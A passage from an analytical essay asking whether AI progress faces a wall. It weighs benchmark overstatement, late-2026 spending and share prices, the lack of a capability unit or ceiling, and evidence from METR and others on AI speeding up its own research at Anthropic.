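Marcus made a slightly different argument, part of which is still unresolved. He wrote in early 2025 that companies demonstrated reasoning models on mathematics and programming because answers in these subjects are plentiful and checkable, and he doubted that the gains would carry over to open-ended work. The gains in checkable subjects have been large. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a research system using an unreleased Anthropic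 model proved an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing by its third day.

Models have had mixed results on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used benchmarks to extrapolate how long a task models should be able to complete, then compared the results with data from inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data showed and 41 times longer than Google's. These results show that benchmark scores overstate how useful the models are at work, but not that the models have stopped improving.

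### Spending and share prices in late 2026

AI companies have committed money on the assumption that progress will continue. OpenAI signed deals in 2025 that could lead it to spend more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Investors have become more nervous. The companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology, lost about $1.8 trillion in value in early November 2026, which Linford linked to the votes on data centres. Anthropic released its record-breaking model that week or the next. A fall in share prices is weak evidence about whether larger models work better, but it matters for the cost limit, because companies can't build without raising money. If investment dried up, AI progress could slow at about the time Nesov expected without having come near any technical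 limit. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a lack of money or a technical limit was the cause, as they did with disk components whose makers had stopped funding them.

### Where the comparison with chips and disks breaks down

AI capability has no agreed unit, unlike disk storage, which is measured in bits. According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI's index sets one older model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score 10 percent higher doesn't mean that a model is 10 percent better at anything in particular. People can always defend the claim of a wall by naming a task that models still fail, or dispute it by naming a score that is rising. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

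AI capability also has no known ceiling. Lithographers knew that k1 could not go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and chip designers knew about the 60-millivolt bound. The scaling formula has a floor for the loss, but the loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows what a model near the floor could do. Without a known ceiling, nobody can calculate how much further AI can improve, and predictions of a wall have less basis in physics than most of the failed forecasts about chips and disks.

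The third difference is that AI now does part of the research that improves it. Keeping Moore's law going came to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If models can do much of the work, AI companies may not need a similar increase in researchers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, 2026, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*). Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. METR thought AI's own contribution might account for about 80 percent of the acceleration, in which case progress without it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR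 had no decisive evidence for this, and AI systems had not yet carried out major training work independently. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at released models could argue for a single jump in the rate of improvement. He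 always doubted this, and thinks that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A late start with reinforcement learning would raise the rate of progress once, while AI that speeds up its own development could raise it again with each new model. Even then, AI research would need computing power for experiments, so its pace would still depend on how fast people can build chip factories and power plants.
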